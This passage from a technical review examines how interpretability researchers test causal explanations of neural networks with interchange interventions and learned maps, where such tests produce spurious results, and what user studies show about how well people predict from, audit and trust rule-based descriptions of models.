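Swapping a value between two runs of the network can test the two researchers' readings. Ana has an income and a clean record but no savings, so *E* = 1 and the network approves her. Ben has only a clean record, so *E* = 0. We run the network on Ana again but replace her *E* with Ben's. Now *G* = clip(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 and *B* is still 0, so the network refuses her. The first researcher predicted this, because Ben has neither income nor savings. The second expected an approval, because Ben's clean record should have kept *E* at 1.

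An algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps it predicts correctly. Over the 64 ordered pairs of applicants, the first algorithm predicts all 64 correctly and the second predicts 46, or 72%. A wrong account of what a neuron does can therefore still score 72%.

In a trained network, a value is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for a reversible map φ that transforms a layer's activations *h* so that the value has its own coordinates. They compute φ(*h*) for two inputs, copy those coordinates from one to the other, and use φ⁻¹ to convert the result back to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that these swaps come out as the algorithm predicts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each value. One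 also has to specify which coordinates belong to which value.

Swap scores, like fidelity, depend on what researchers sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines a score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. If a test swaps each of an algorithm's ten inner values with probability 0.1, it changes one value on average. With probability 0.5, it changes five on average, which is a much harsher test of the same algorithm.

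Asiaee also shows how uncertain such averages are. To know a score to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, a standard bound requires

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

swaps. At 95% confidence, that means 738 swaps for a margin of five percentage points and 18,445 for one point. The bound assumes that researchers fix the number in advance. If they watch the results and stop when they like, a simple corrected bound after 1,000 swaps gives a margin of about 9.5 points instead of 4.3. Asiaee reports that a method which adapts to the variance of the results needs 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in the paper's experiments than the simple correction does.

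### Can one find any algorithm in any network?

Searching for a map creates a new problem, because a flexible enough map can itself supply the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers.

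Another circuit has different inner values. One records whether the first pair matches, but the circuit never uses it. The other is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but we can work that out from the two values, since the final answer is "same" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. We can therefore find the obvious algorithm in this circuit too, by using a map that combines the two values.

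Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If we allow any reversible map, every network can be mapped perfectly to every algorithm for its task, provided that

- the possible inputs can be listed;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every output is reachable from every layer;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in the right order;
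- the network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because each input produces distinct activations, a map can in principle identify the inputs from them, compute the algorithm's answer, and output activations that lead to that answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem by also testing networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi are at a bar and that Kristi gives something to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's inner value is the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, swaps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. The map also worked on trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn the task.

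The scores followed the model's real ability more closely when the maps could only rotate or reflect the activations. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, such maps came close to perfect accuracy only once training was complete. A flexible map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout. Running the same search on an untrained copy is therefore a useful control, because if it succeeds there too, the score is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

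Perfect maps may also be hard to find in practice. For the task with two pairs, Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its score stayed near 50% even with their flexible maps. They attribute this to the maps' limited capacity.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of implementation, because a suitable map does give exact control over the network. They compare the result with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that under loose definitions almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They reply that implementing an algorithm isn't enough for a good explanation, which should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm should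 also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down.

The results with names give this reply some support. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' map had low accuracy on names that hadn't appeared in its training. But their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so a test on new data is informative only if the data differ enough from the training data. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which values located by linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

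I find this the stronger of the two usual replies. The other is to allow only linear maps, on the theory that networks store concepts as directions. Geiger and colleagues think linear maps may often be sensible, but there is evidence that some networks store information in other ways. If so, the restriction could hide a real mechanism.

### Spurious results with linear maps

The restriction doesn't exclude every false finding either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that picks singular or plural verbs correctly and has one additional neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. Nothing later in the network uses this neuron, but a swap can still make it look as if gender controls the verb.

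Suppose the additional neuron has the value −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a second number leads to a plural verb when it is positive. (These values are invented.) Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their activations are

man: (−2, −1)

woman: (2, −1).

A swap can also be made along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. Giving the man's sentence the woman's value along it adds 2 to both of the sentence's numbers and produces (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the network continues "the man" with "are". The swap carried a difference from a neuron that doesn't affect the network's output into a number that does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

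They found such features in real language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Pythia-1b, another small open model, they deliberately produced the false link between gender and verbs. Their second case concerns whether Llama-3.1-8B has an inner value for carrying a one when it adds two-digit numbers. This case is more troubling because the algorithm is plausible, while nobody would believe the link between gender and verbs.

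Adding 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model has a value that records the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should produce 81. Rotations alone couldn't do this reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could. Someone who looked only at the results of this copying might conclude that they had found the carrying step.

Two further checks suggest otherwise. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could be lined up for a genuine feature, the agreement in number between a subject and its verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also removed the two dimensions that the map had found and let the model add as usual. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. So the model hardly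 needs these dimensions for addition, but the small drop doesn't prove that they are unused, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Researchers disagree about which swaps are spurious. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which a swap draws on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that this isn't necessarily a fault, because a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues object more broadly to joining any two directions that operate independently in the model, whether or not later layers ignore one of them. They treat Makelov and colleagues' illusion as a special case. They concede that "independently" is hard to define for a deep network and offer only conditions that should usually be sufficient.

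## Do people understand and check these forms better?

An auditor who has confirmed that the "2 of 3" rule matches the loan neuron may then use it to predict whether a given applicant gets the loan, or to find an applicant whom the bank approves but shouldn't. Experiments have measured how well people do these two tasks, how convincing they find the explanation, and how sure they are of their answers. High scores on one measure don't always come with high scores on the others.

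*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. A model is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, anyone can apply the rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, but few people would accept it.

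### Predicting the output

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared tables, trees and rules as ways of presenting decisions about credit applications to 51 non-experts. Participants did better with tables than with trees or rules on a combination of accuracy, speed and confidence, according to a summary in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019). They generally made more mistakes, answered more slowly and felt less confident when the models were larger.

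Tables may do well because a reader only has to find the right row. However, complete tables quickly become very long, so this advantage probably depends on having few questions or merging many rows.

Other studies favoured trees, over tables in Subramanian and colleagues (1992) and over rules in Allahyari and Lavesson (2011). But Allahyari and Lavesson asked people how understandable the models seemed, rather than testing whether they could use them. Booth and colleagues suggest that expertise explains part of the disagreement and count Allahyari and Lavesson's participants as experts, but Fürnkranz and colleagues describe them as 100 students.

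Booth and colleagues ran their own experiment on whether logically equivalent descriptions are equally easy to use. The loan decision, for example, can take any of these forms:

- Approve if one or more of these hold: income and savings; income and a clean record; savings and a clean record.
- Approve if all of these hold: income or savings; income or a clean record; savings or a clean record.
- Approve if none of these hold: no income and no savings; no income and a past default; no savings and a past default.

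The first is in disjunctive normal form, which many researchers assume is the easiest to read. The second is in conjunctive normal form. The third puts a negation in front of a whole group of conditions.

The experiment used eight such forms, including the binary decision diagrams described earlier, and presented them all as indented lists in plain English. Each of 25 participants answered 60 questions about highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks. Each question described a situation and a program's rule, and the participant had to say whether the program would take a particular action. The experiment deliberately included some programs that behaved badly, such as one that made a car merge left when another car was there, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense.

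The participants answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. Disjunctive normal form didn't make them significantly more accurate, faster or more confident. The subject matter had a much larger effect, and 17 of the 25 participants named the hand game as the hardest. Longer formulas took more time but didn't significantly reduce accuracy.

Negating whole groups of conditions affected accuracy, but the statistical evidence is weak (*p* = 0.046). Booth and colleagues tested six logical properties against three measures and found three effects, with *p*-values from 0.025 to 0.046. In 18 tests, chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05 on average. The participants' comments are more persuasive, since 23 of the 25 said that "none of" was particularly hard. When people need to predict a single decision, avoiding negated groups therefore seems more useful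 than converting a short formula into a particular normal form.

Booth and colleagues planned to test two more forms but dropped them after pilot studies because participants weren't willing to work through the long lists involved.

### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the rules themselves. They wrote sets of rules for choosing meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and never spent more than five minutes on a question.

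In three tasks, participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, and decided whether its correctness would change if one fact about the alien changed. The table shows how features of the rules affected the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicine version | Meal version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
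| One more term in each conclusion | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts spelled out in the rules instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| Each condition appears one more time | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. A bank might define "sound finances" as "steady income and savings" and use that name in several rules. Lage and colleagues found that people were faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time, even though this made the lines longer. They had expected the names to help, and suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

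The effects of concepts were statistically significant in both versions, and those of repetition in neither. The paper's text reports significant effects for the two kinds of length only in the meal version, but the printed *p*-values are significant only in the medicine version.

The comparison between concepts and rules isn't quite even. People could skip rules that didn't apply, but they had to use every concept to answer the questions. They were also seeing each definition for the first time. A loan officer who has used the term "sound finances" for years might not need the extra time.

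None of these features had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this led people to slow down rather than make more mistakes. In a busy office, where people can't always take more time, the same rules might well lead to more errors.

Using an ontology to produce explanations, as Confalonieri and colleagues' TREPAN Reloaded (2019) does, can help avoid unfamiliar concepts. For example, if the ontology classifies salaries and pensions as kinds of income, a decision tree could test for income first and distinguish between the two only where necessary. According to the summary of the user study in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), people understood explanations better when the structure resembled their own understanding of the data.

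This fits the idea that familiar concepts take less effort to understand. But the test that best predicts a network's output may combine inputs in a way that people have no word for. If a program chooses a more familiar test instead, the tree may be easier to read but match the network less closely.

### Finding an error

The question about changing one fact was the hardest of the three in Lage and colleagues' experiment on length. Participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer it than to predict a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were about a fifth to a quarter as high. An auditor looking for errors faces a harder version of this task, because nobody tells her which fact to change.

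*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested something close to an auditor's task. Its 62 participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, and a specification that limited what the blue team's robots could do. To win, the blue team had to bring the flag home without running into a red robot. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win.

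The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. It can express that something must happen at some point in a given period, or hold throughout it. Suppose a specification requires a blue robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and be home by step 40. If a red robot stands on one possible route, the specification is invalid, because it doesn't rule out that route. A reader who finds a safe route and stops checking will wrongly call the specification valid.

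Participants chose from three answers: the specification is valid, no plan can meet it, or some plan that meets it loses. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering all the plans.

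Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole problem. The complexity of the specification made no significant difference either, although even the longest had only 49 symbols. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28), but their scores still varied widely.

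By contrast, participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment, who also read logical conditions in English, got 92.6% right. The groups and subjects differed, and Siu and colleagues offered three answers instead of two. But the biggest difference is probably that Booth and colleagues asked about one situation, while Siu and colleagues asked about every possible plan.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which people judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better, although they all had some training in logic. They too had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with ones that satisfied it.

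Computers can take over part of this work. If a formal check returns a counterexample, the reader only has to judge that one case. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example plans together with a specification, or asking them which of several specifications is valid. They also suggest training people to look for violations, as auditors are trained to do. They have not tested these ideas.

Comparing a readable form with a trusted description also makes errors easier to find. Leandro's MONK-3 formula looks complete on its own, but its missing clause is obvious next to the published definition. An auditor of a real bank rarely has such a definition, so she has to rely on her own knowledge of what the rule should be.

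### Feeling confident

In Booth and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4.56 out of 5 on average. They tended to be less confident about wrong answers, so low confidence was a useful sign of a possible error.

In Siu and colleagues' experiment, participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A modest difference might not show up in such a small group, but their confidence clearly wasn't a reliable guide to whether they were right.

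The difference between the two tasks may explain why the results differ. People usually notice when they lose track of a nested condition, but someone who overlooks a losing plan has no reason to feel unsure, because the winning plan she found does win. A bank should therefore be cautious about accepting a rule just because an experienced reviewer feels certain.

How easy a form feels is also an imperfect guide to how accurately people use it. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, difficulty ratings mostly followed the time people needed but showed no clear relation to their accuracy. Lage and colleagues add that online workers may prefer forms they can finish quickly because they then earn more per hour.

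### Finding a rule convincing

Programs that extract rules usually try to keep them short. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find short rules more plausible. They generated pairs of rules that made the same prediction, one shorter and one longer, and asked people online which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell, while the long rule used its broad gills, smooth stalk, single ring and brown spores.

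Most pairs of rules had similar accuracy and covered similar numbers of cases, so the longer rule was usually not much better on either measure. The table shows the Kendall's τ correlation between a rule's length and people's preference for it. A positive value means people tended to prefer longer rules.

| Subject | Judgments | τ | τ after a test on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 | – |
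| Films | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and showed no significant preference between longer and shorter rules for the other two subjects.

People may have preferred longer rules because they misread "and". "She invited friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who aren't colleagues, whereas in a rule both conditions must hold. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with additional test questions that only people who understood the logical "and" could answer. They analysed the two subjects where people had preferred longer rules, and the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. The share of people who failed the entry quiz also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The remaining participants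 may have been more careful in other ways too, so the change for cities isn't necessarily due to their understanding of "and".

Fürnkranz and colleagues also connect the preference for longer rules with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement" to be more probable than "a bank teller". That judgment is always wrong, because everyone who fits the first description also fits the second. It is also a mistake to assume that a longer rule must be more accurate, but it can be, because an additional condition reduces the number of cases a rule covers and may raise the share of them it predicts correctly.

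Familiarity with the subject may also matter. In Allahyari and Lavesson's study, people found larger models more understandable for a dataset about labour, which the researchers expected them to know something about, and smaller ones more understandable for a dataset about contact lenses. In 1993, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

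Plausibility can conflict with other goals. A sufficient reason for a loan decision leaves out every answer that isn't needed, so it is shorter but may be less convincing. A bank that chose explanations by how much its customers liked them could add conditions that had no effect on the decision.

Statistics don't always help people judge a rule. In one experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and another for 29 of 55 (53%). The one-point difference means almost nothing, because the margins of error are about 3 and 13 points. Across all the pairs of rules, people tended to prefer the one with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24), but the number of films covered had no significant effect on their preference. Showing the margin of error next to the percentage might help, though the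 experiment didn't test this.

### Why there are so few tests with readers

In their July 2026 review, Stan and colleagues describe studies with human participants as scarce. They recommend user studies, or evaluations designed around auditors' work, wherever the stakes are high.

Siu and colleagues had found the same problem in a narrower field. They searched for papers published from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as a way to make systems interpretable, and found 25. No one other than the authors tried to interpret the specifications in any of them. Only three of the papers cited social science research that supported their approach.

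Researchers often count rules or conditions instead of testing how well people understand a model. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that such counts roughly track reading time but can miss what makes a form difficult. In their experiments, one new concept slowed people down about as much as five or six extra rules. A program that introduces new concepts to shorten its list of rules could therefore make the list slower to use.

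Scoring feature labels with a language model is much cheaper than recruiting people, but it doesn't show whether a person could use a label to notice that the model being explained is relying on the wrong thing.

Fuzzy rules add another difficulty because readers have to account for how far each condition holds as well as combine the conditions. Researchers could test this by asking doctors what Leandro's heart disease formula predicts for a patient who partly fits each of its two descriptions of a healthy person.
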